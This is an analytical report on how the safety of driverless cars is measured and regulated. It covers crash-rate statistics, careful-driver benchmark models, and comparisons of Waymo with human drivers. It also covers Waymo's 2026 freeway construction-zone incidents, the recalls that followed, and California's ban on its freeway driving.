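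A company can finish a trial of driverless cars without a serious injury and still learn very little about whether the cars meet its safety target. Suppose, using invented figures, that careful drivers have one serious-injury crash every 10 million miles and that a driverless fleet covers 5 million miles in a trial. If the cars are as safe as those drivers, the expected number of such crashes is 0.5. If crashes are independent random events, the chance of seeing none is *e*^−0.5, or 61%. If the cars are twice as dangerous, the expected number is 1, and the chance of seeing none is still 37%.

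Deaths are rarer still. The Law Commissions cite calculations by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and the driving-technology company Mobileye that comparing death rates would take billions of miles of test driving. The Commissions concluded that a safety standard would be most useful after deployment, when a regulator could compare the cars with human drivers in Great Britain and suspend authorisation if the cars consistently did worse. They still wanted ministers to publish a measurable standard in advance, because deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political question.

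The department's objections to a numerical threshold are convincing when it is used as an entry test, but much weaker when it applies to a fleet that has already driven hundreds of millions of miles. Ministers will have to report every year on whether the cars are as safe as the Act intends, and without a threshold set beforehand they can explain away almost any disappointing figure. Companies would also benefit from knowing what result would lose them their permission. A sensible compromise would be to test behaviour before authorisation and to publish a crash-rate threshold that takes effect only once a fleet has driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

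### The careful driver as a formula

Regulators can also define the careful driver mathematically and run the formula through a simulated emergency. If the formula avoids the crash, the automated car should too. UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, did this in Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a person stays available to take over. The regulation contains two driver models for situations such as another vehicle suddenly cutting in, and the simpler one works like this:

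| Step | Value in Regulation 157 |
|---|---|
| Notices the other vehicle | When it strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane |
| Judges the risk | Takes 0.4 seconds |
| Begins to brake | 0.75 seconds later, if a collision is less than 2 seconds away |
| Brakes fully | 0.6 seconds later, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity (about 7.6 m/s²) |

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car at 40 km/h moves in front of it. The gap closes at 5.6 metres a second. It shrinks by 6.4 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the model driver brakes, and by another 3.6 metres before the two speeds match. The model driver avoids the crash if the gap is at least about 10 metres when the other car begins to stray. With a gap of 8 metres it crashes, so the regulation's guidance would class the crash as unpreventable by a competent and careful person.

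The other model in the regulation uses both vehicles' movements to predict a collision, and it brakes in proportion to the danger. It can start braking gently well before the simpler model would react.

Real drivers do not behave like either model. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and radar. In each near-crash, another vehicle had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's reaction from the reconstructed events and let each model drive instead.

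The simpler model reacted in 34 of the 38 cases. It braked later than the real driver in 27 of those, and its median delay across all 34 was half a second. It crashed in three. The anticipating model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the driver in 28 of the 38 cases and once reacted to a vehicle two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the simpler model did not behave like the careful driver it was supposed to represent and that the anticipating model seemed overly careful.

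The researchers chose near-crashes, so they selected drivers who had avoided a crash, which favors the humans in the crash count. The advantage is probably small, because only three of the 685 cut-in events in the original selection were crashes. The volunteers were also unlikely to be exceptional drivers, since two-thirds of those in the sample were under 35, so a model of a careful driver should have reacted at least as quickly as they did. The test covered only one kind of emergency, in which the driver braked instead of steering away, so it does not show how the models perform in the regulation's other scenarios.

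If the driver model reacts too slowly, a regulator can approve a car that crashes where an attentive person would have stopped, and if it reacts too readily, the regulator may demand that a car avoid crashes no careful person could have prevented. Olleja and colleagues traced the simple model's three crashes to cases where the other vehicle moved sideways quickly but the model still used its fixed reaction time.

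Waymo's researchers had criticised fixed reaction times for a similar reason, and built a model whose response time depends on the situation. They called it NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. Waymo (2022) says this level of performance "doesn't exist in the human population", because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. The company uses NIEON as a benchmark when deciding whether new software is ready.

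Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, compared the two in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The crashes came from an earlier Waymo simulation study of 72 fatal collisions between 2008 and 2017. Claims Journal (2021) noted that the earlier study was not an independent assessment. For the new comparison, they kept 16 simulated conflicts in which Waymo's software had to respond to someone else's sudden action.

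| Result in 16 simulated conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The difference in crashes avoided is only two events, too few to establish a general advantage. The estimated injury risk was lower for Waymo's software in every event, which is more persuasive, but that estimate depends on the company's own simulation and model of the human driver.

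NIEON also starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. This isolates the emergency response, which is what the researchers wanted to study. But if the software approaches a blind corner too fast, the imaginary human does too, and the comparison cannot reveal the mistake. People in the British workshops meant anticipating such hazards when they described good driving, so a car could outperform NIEON and still fall short of their idea of a careful driver.

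An independent body could improve on both attempts by testing a model like NIEON against recorded crashes and near-crashes that no manufacturer had selected. The body would also need to let the model set its own approach speed in at least some scenarios.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

Most people want self-driving vehicles to be more than slightly safer than human-driven ones. In a 2019 survey, Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable, for either self-driving or human-driven vehicles. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe to be accepted equally. About half the respondents hoped for a risk a hundred times lower than that of current traffic.

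American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. A hundredfold improvement would mean roughly one death in 8 billion miles, more than thirty times the distance covered by Waymo's safety data up to March 2026 (Quartz, 2026). A regulator that required this improvement could not tell for many years whether any company had achieved it.

In three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan traced such demands to a dislike of algorithms and to people's belief that they drive better than average. Nees had also found this belief, and Shariff and his co-authors found it hard to change.

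Some of these drivers may be right. In the illustration above, if the same tenth of motorists did all the risky driving, they would pull the average crash rate up to 1.9, and the other 90% would be safer than average. Most people are surely poor judges of their own skill, but a sober and attentive driver has good reason to reject "safer than average" as a promise.

Survey answers may also exaggerate how much safety drives people's choices. The Department for Transport cites research by DG Cities in which many respondents did not treat safety as a priority, although raising the standard above the careful and competent driver could significantly increase support. The demand for a car a hundred times safer is best understood as a warning about how people may react to a crash. It gives companies a reason to aim well above the legal minimum, but that level of safety is too hard to verify to be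 the minimum itself.

### Deploying early or waiting

High safety standards can also lead to more deaths if they keep a useful technology off the road. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known version of this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They simulated American road deaths under many sets of assumptions and compared admitting driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early admission saved more lives over the long term in every case they examined, often over half a million more.

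Suppose, as a simplified example, that human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths a year in one part of the traffic. Driverless cars take over that part now, when they are 10% safer than those drivers, and improve steadily until they are 75% safer after ten years. On average they prevent 42.5% of the deaths, or 4,250 over the decade. If regulators instead wait ten years for the same cars to become 75% safer in testing, those 4,250 people die. Introducing the cars early saves even more lives if they learn faster on public roads than in tests.

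The result changes if early crashes turn the public against the cars. Suppose the government bans them after two years because of a series of deaths, and the ban lasts until year fifteen. The cars will have saved about 330 lives. If regulators had instead waited until year ten and allowed a better car on the road, it would have saved 3,750 by year fifteen. Kalra and Groves's argument is therefore strongest where people will tolerate some deaths caused by machines while the technology improves, and the surveys give reason to doubt that they will.

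Early deployment also requires knowing that a car is 10% safer before it has driven very far, which RAND's own calculations show is difficult. If a regulator allows a car on the road based on overly optimistic simulations, the car may be 10% more dangerous than the drivers it replaces, and the extra deaths will accumulate while officials wait for the statistics.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a fall in total deaths can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. If driverless cars changed a city's annual traffic deaths from 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians to 50 people in cars and 30 pedestrians, total deaths would fall by 20% but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%. Transport for London told the Law Commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in London in 2019, compared with 575 people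 in cars. A standard that counted only total deaths could reward a company for protecting its passengers while it neglected everyone outside the car.

If applied rigidly, a ban on any increase in risk for any group could block a car that saved fifty lives but caused one extra death. Companies can usually avoid this trade-off by making the car slow down or wait, although passengers' trips then take longer. Regulators should require this before accepting more pedestrian deaths in exchange for fewer passenger deaths.

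Koopman also objects that good averages can excuse negligent driving. A motorist who runs a red light and kills someone cannot escape prosecution by pointing to twenty years without a crash. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. The Law Commissions warned that under a low standard, a driverless car could occasionally crash the way a drunk driver does, and the authorities would accept this as part of the system.

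Their solution was to separate the fleet's standard from the response to each incident. A regulator could fine a company for breaking a traffic rule and order improvements even if its cars were safer than human drivers overall. It would withdraw permission only if similar incidents seemed likely to push the fleet below the standard. This answers much of Koopman's objection and keeps most of the benefit of early deployment, provided the regulator acts quickly when a software fault could affect the whole fleet.

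## What does the crash record show?

A regulator can hold a fleet to a crash-rate standard only if someone can measure the rate fairly. Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Anyone can download the reports, but dividing the number of reports by the miles driven gives a misleading crash rate.

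*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel had 68% fewer comparable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Between July 2021 and December 2024, the cars drove about 50 million miles and were involved in 372 separate incidents on public roads. That is 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes. The two rates count different things, because companies had to report almost any physical contact, while a driver who scrapes a bumper rarely calls the police. Removing the incidents that an ordinary person would not have reported left 64, or 1.28 per million miles.

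Other features of the reports can mislead. Two companies often file on the same crash, so Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the amount of damage that triggers a report, so totals from before and after that date are not comparable. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that companies also label driverless trips differently. Waymo enters "None" for the type of operator, while Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, entered "Remote", so a search of the 2021–2024 reports for "None" returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company.

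Towing is also a poor measure of crash severity. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. The automated car was usually stationary when the other vehicle hit it, so damage alone would not explain this difference. Fleet operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the cause is a cracked sensor.

### How to build a human benchmark

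A fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers first requires counting the same unit for both. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own crashed cars, so Waymo compares its rate with the second figure. Using the first would make a fleet that drove as well as people look about three-quarters worse.

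Researchers then choose how severe a crash must be to count. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor crashes are common, so they reveal differences after fewer miles. However, they are also the crashes people most often fail to report. Few people fail to report a serious injury, but a fleet must drive many miles before it has enough of these crashes to compare.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. To correct for this, Waymo divides human drivers' police-reported injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes involving airbag deployments or serious injuries.

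The human benchmark also has to cover the same kinds of roads and places as the driverless cars. Waymo leaves freeways out of its human benchmark, uses crash and mileage data from the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. Crash rates are higher late at night, so this omission may make a taxi service that is busy then look less safe than it is.

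### Waymo's count of its own crashes

Waymo's researchers set out this method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. According to Jang's summary, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The company has since applied the same method to more miles and published the results itself. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 220 million miles to the end of March 2026.

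The newest figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published reductions.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
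|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

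Chance could not plausibly produce gaps this large. Even the serious-injury figure is fairly secure, although it rests on only three crashes. With three crashes observed, the 95% interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and lists the case as "unknown" if it cannot get one, so a few serious-injury crashes may be missing from the count. Five more would still leave a reduction of 86%.

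The "expected" column is the weaker point because it is an estimate. Waymo announced in September that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, and explained in a footnote that it had estimated the number of injury crashes prevented and assumed one injured person per crash. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected total falls from 1,023 to about 696 and the number prevented from 841 to about 514, though injury crashes are still 74% below the expected total.

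The choice of benchmark also explains why Waymo appears to do much better in some cities than in others. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rate is similar in the two cities, at 0.67 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Much of the San Francisco reduction therefore depends on whether human drivers really crash that often on the streets Waymo uses.

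### Two studies from the insurance world

Teoh and his colleagues use a very different benchmark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, paid for their study, which they have submitted to a journal. The three researchers read every crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They also counted the crashes they classed as "maybe", which made the result less favourable to Waymo.

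The human figures came from police records in Arizona, California and Texas covering 222 billion miles, again excluding freeways. The study did not correct for unreported crashes, because reading the narratives was meant to deal with that problem. Waymo's crash rate was between 60% and 75% lower than the human rate at 95% confidence, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. Waymo cars drove into the back of another vehicle twice in 50 million miles, 91% less often than human drivers.

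Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles. The rate for cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this comes from three crashes and is compatible with anything from a large reduction to more than a threefold increase. Waymo later counted nine injury crashes with cyclists against an expected 65, which is better evidence.

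The researchers used their judgement to exclude most of the incidents, so the comparison depends on how many they wrongly excluded. They left out 308 of Waymo's driverless incidents as too minor. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, and it would reach that number only if 139 of the excluded incidents, nearly half, were reportable after all. Across all companies, police had some involvement in 16% of the excluded incidents. If the same share of Waymo's excluded incidents belonged in the count, its crash rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

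In this study, the human injury rate for San Francisco is 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo weights its figure towards the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's approach is closer to a like-for-like comparison, but it relies on more modelling.

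Even when the figures least favourable to Waymo are combined, its injury rate is 55% lower than the human rate. Waymo's rate of 0.67 includes minor injuries that someone only alleged, while the IIHS study's human rate of 1.49 for all the cities includes only injuries in police records. The size of the safety gain is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that Waymo is safer than human drivers on these streets.

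The insurance-claims study, by Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the reinsurer Swiss Re and at Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. It used no police records. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with recent human-driven models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer equipment alone does not explain the difference.

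Claims are useful because people who are injured or whose cars are damaged have a financial reason to file them. But people can take months to file, and Waymo took part in the claims research and published it. The IIHS study had separate funding, though Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with researchers from Waymo and Swiss Re. Such collaboration is normal in a small field, and the checklist probably improved the work, but the groups are likely to share some assumptions.

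### What the miles can prove about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically meaningful result. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made this problem well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016), which estimated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability.

Suppose fatal crashes occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

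*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = 2.996 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

The American traffic death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). If the human rate is taken as 1.2, a fleet must drive 250 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000012) without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers, and 500 million to show that it is at least twice as safe.

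A safe fleet can easily fail this test. If driverless cars had a fifth as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers, they would average 0.6 in 250 million miles, and the chance of having none would be only 55%. Smaller improvements are much harder to prove. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer takes roughly 4.5 billion miles, even if the number of fatal crashes matches what that improvement predicts.

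The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for a city taxi, because it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved and includes freeways and country roads. Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. They found no fatal crash involving any company's Level 4 cars up to the end of 2024. But over Waymo's 50 million miles, human drivers would have been in only 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33% chance of none.

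By June 2026, the expected number had risen to about six. Waymo has classified three crashes as "serious injury or worse," a category that includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. The table gives the upper limit on Waymo's fatal-crash rate for each possible number of fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate compatible with the record, per 100 million miles | Below 2.2, the human rate on similar roads? | Below 1.2, the national death rate? |
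|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 2.3 | No | No |
| 3 | 2.9 | No | No |

The conclusion about deaths therefore depends on how two or three police officers filled in a form. Waymo's cars are probably also involved in fewer deaths, because the number of serious injuries is low and the same kinds of crash cause both. This inference would be wrong if the cars had some rare fault that tended to kill people outright. These calculations also count every death equally, including that of a speeding motorist who runs into a stationary Waymo.

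### Cruise, Zoox, Tesla and Apollo Go

No other company's record comes close to supporting such conclusions. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the other American operators published little or no mileage data.

Cruise is the best-documented of the other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found a higher driverless crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in San Francisco, when Cruise had about 750,000 driverless miles and Waymo about a million. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported incidents serious enough for a police report, against 18% of Waymo's. These percentages can be calculated without mileage, but they don't show which company crashed more often, because a company that avoided minor crashes would have a higher share of serious ones.

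Zoox had ten police-reportable crashes in the same study, but none happened in driverless operation, so they provide little evidence about its present taxis. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in 2025, after the period covered by Teoh and Jang's comparison with human drivers. Its better-known safety figures concern a different product, FSD (Supervised), whose driver must watch the road. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a claim that cars using FSD (Supervised) go about 1.5 million miles between minor collisions, against 0.23 million for the average driver. Part of that difference is due to the supervising driver, so the figure does not apply to a Tesla with nobody at the wheel. The average also includes many old cars with no safety technology. Companies do not report crashes in China to NHTSA, so these American studies contain no evidence about Apollo Go's services there.

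A University of Michigan test gives an extreme example of how badly a Level 4 system can drive. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, free, downloadable Level 4 software, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as human drivers, and showed only 6 of 14 driving skills. No commercial taxi service relies on that result, and test scenarios are harder than ordinary traffic. Still, Waymo's good record would not justify approving this software, and the same reasoning applies, though less starkly, to any competitor with its own sensors, software and staff.

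Some patterns seem to extend beyond one company. Jang used an AI model to sort every operator's crash narratives and compared the mix of crash types with a national sample of human crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles struck driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars struck them. The ratio was similar with Waymo left out, but that result is based on few crashes and has a wide margin of error. These findings can't establish that the other companies are safe, because a smaller share of crashes does not mean a lower crash rate.

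### Objections to the favourable figures

The most obvious worry is that the companies hold the data. Waymo supplies the crash reports, the narratives and the mileage, and it chooses what to emphasise. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) refocused its data page on the most severe outcomes, though minor crashes remain in its downloadable files. The narratives can also omit important details. Jang found that 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment looked too minor to report from the narrative alone, because it never mentioned the airbag. Studies that rely on narratives may therefore miss some serious crashes. The IIHS study relies largely on them, although Teoh and colleagues also checked the separate airbag field.

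Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold for its injury rate to match the human benchmark. Its latest figures, compared with its totals for March 2026, imply about 30.6 million driverless miles in its two Californian areas between April and June. The state's utilities commission recorded 33.3 million across California in the following three months, which is consistent, though Waymo supplies those numbers too. Hiding injury crashes would be risky because the injured people, the police and the insurers would all know about them. Concealment is possible, since Cruise withheld facts about a crash, but that case involved one event, and investigators found out.

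Software changes are harder to deal with because Waymo combines miles driven by many versions, some of them years old. Suppose a new version drove 10 million miles and had injury crashes as often as human drivers do. It would have about 31 more injury crashes than the fleet usually has over that distance, but the published reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%. Anyone who looked at those miles separately would see 38 injury crashes instead of the usual seven and notice the problem at once. Waymo replies that dividing the miles makes each result less certain, which is true of deaths and serious injuries. But its fleet drove about 50 million miles between April and June, which is enough to report injury crashes by quarter.

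Quartz cites analysts who object that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. If Waymo drives more on slow streets than people do, some of the reduction in injuries comes from the streets. The neighbourhood weighting corrects for part of this, but it does not distinguish a quiet side street from the six-lane road it leads to. Waymo also drove in difficult conditions, as 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. None of the results covers snow or freeways, so they don't show whether California was right to restrict Waymo's freeway service. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

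Empty cars lower the injury figures too. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes had nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has a driver who could be injured. Jang found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often crashes caused an injury. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good reply because it suggests that most of the reduction comes from a drop in severe collisions.

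All the main rate studies count crashes regardless of who caused them. This includes crashes that a car causes by braking needlessly in front of other drivers, though it also seems hard on Waymo. In the IIHS study's 64 crashes, 44% of Waymo's cars were standing still, and the researchers thought a Waymo was or might have been the main contributor in only 10. Waymo's smallest reduction is in rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. The IIHS study found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, but the margin of error just includes no difference. The evidence suggests that Waymo does not have a large problem with braking, but a small one is still possible.

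Even a perfect count of crashes would omit some dangerous driving. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records omit untouched vehicles too. If a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the published rate excludes that injury. This omission matters more for cars that usually respond to trouble by stopping. A car that drives into closed roadworks and stops just short of the workers also adds miles to the record without adding a crash. If a fleet did this once every million miles, it would have happened about 270 times over the distance Waymo has driven, without raising the crash rate unless a car failed to stop in time.

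## How have driverless cars coped with roadworks, floods and other sudden changes?

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or roadworks at least 24 times between April and November 2026. Waymo reported no collisions in the latest eleven incidents, so these did not affect its crash rate, even though some of its cars had driven into areas where construction crews work. Driverless cars have also had trouble with floods, stopped school buses, smoke, police directions and a power cut.

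### The spring incursions and the June recall

Waymo began running driverless taxis on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The earliest incidents in Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), happened the following April in Phoenix, Arizona. Cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

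On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that police chased a Waymo that month as it carried Elliot Slade and his fiancée through a construction zone. Slade recalled signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. The car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

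The public learned little of this at the time. In a statement published by SFist (2026), Waymo attributed the pause to "recent technical learnings" and named no incident. The number of incursions appeared in the recall filing of 17 June, about four weeks later.

The recall covered 3,871 cars, all those with the fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo owned them all, so it could repair them by sending out new software. It told regulators that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. Press reports date the return to freeways to July, and on 29 July Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, still described it as beginning, so service probably resumed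 in stages.

### Why a car enters a closed lane

In Phoenix, temporary signs contradicted what a car's stored map would normally show. A ramp is open on almost every night of the year, so a system that relies heavily on its map needs strong evidence before it treats the ramp as closed. Suppose the ramp is closed on one night in a thousand, and the software is a hundred times as likely to report a closure sign when there is one as when there isn't. After such a report, the odds of a closure are

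(1 ÷ 999) × 100 ≈ 0.1,

or a probability of about 9%. If the company also has a roadworks schedule that makes a closure 90% likely that night, the same report raises the probability to 99.9%. Real software may not do this sum explicitly, but a network trained mostly on open ramps can acquire a similar bias.

Waymo's remedy included identifying planned roadworks more reliably in advance. This helps only when the schedule is accurate, and a crew repairing a burst pipe may have given no notice.

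The Bay Area incursions add the problem of priorities. Suppose that staying behind a sudden hazard scores 80 on the planner's scale, on which lower is better. Moving between the cones scores 30 for its own collision risk, plus *p* × *w*, where *p* is the probability that the lane is closed and *w* is the penalty for entering a closed lane. The car moves over if

30 + *pw* < 80, which means *pw* < 50.

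If *w* is only 40, the car enters even when it is certain that the lane is closed. If *w* is 100, it enters whenever *p* is below one half. A car can therefore enter a closed lane either because *w* is set too low or because it fails to recognise the closure. Raising *w* to 200 would keep the car out whenever *p* is above one quarter, but a stray cone that pushed *p* to 0.3 could leave the car stuck behind a real hazard.

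The June software improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority and made the car slow down when it might be inside one. Slowing down helps even if the car cannot tell whether the road is closed, because it can then stop in a shorter distance. With firm braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 84 metres to stop from 65 mph and 24 metres from 35 mph. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles near roadworks and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

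### Back on the freeways, and off again

Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after the update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites later recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, cited three Waymo cars that entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Accounts of the timing differ. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates a construction-zone entry to 5 November, while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says the three cars entered on separate occasions.

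On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, a moving roadblock of patrol cars that slows or holds back the traffic behind it, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. A Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked that too, according to Rivers. A traffic break has no cones or closure signs, so the car has to recognise that a slow patrol car ahead is controlling the road and, unlike most slow vehicles, should not be overtaken.

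The DMV responded on 11 November by changing Waymo's permit to bar driverless operation and testing on every freeway in the state. It called the service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective work. When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo said it had also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Austin and Miami.

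To return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide enough evidence that its cars notice and safely handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and other changes on the road, according to ABC Audio's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV will then review the corrections, but its public statement sets no pass mark, such as a number of closures the cars must handle without error. A demonstration on a few familiar closures would be poor evidence, because the incursions continued after Waymo judged its June software ready for the freeways.

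Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November. It covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the company's whole driverless fleet. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The DMV's conditions appear unchanged.

The available counts do not show whether the June update reduced the risk. Waymo's first filing lists 13 incursions over 38 days in the spring, and the later documents list 11 incidents over 40 days in the autumn. The fleet had grown by then, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen. But the spring list omits some events that Waymo considered, the two recalls cover different groups of cars, and the company paused some freeway driving in April. A fair comparison would require the number of closures the cars encountered in each period, including those they handled correctly.

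Waymo told the DMV that the November encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. This is relevant because a car that enters a closed lane slowly and stops is much less dangerous than one that continues at 65 mph. But eleven incidents are too few to show that incursions are harmless, and the DMV did not have to wait for a car to hit a worker before acting. If each incident had the same independent chance of causing a collision, a record of no collisions would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 24%.

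### Floods and stopped school buses

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Engadget reported that this happened in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impossible to cross, slowed down and drove into it anyway.

Cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface of water, so a car may detect a flood but not its depth. Stopping on a fast road also risks a collision from behind. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for a shallow puddle, but the car may still lose control in deep water. The filing does not explain why the software slowed the car.

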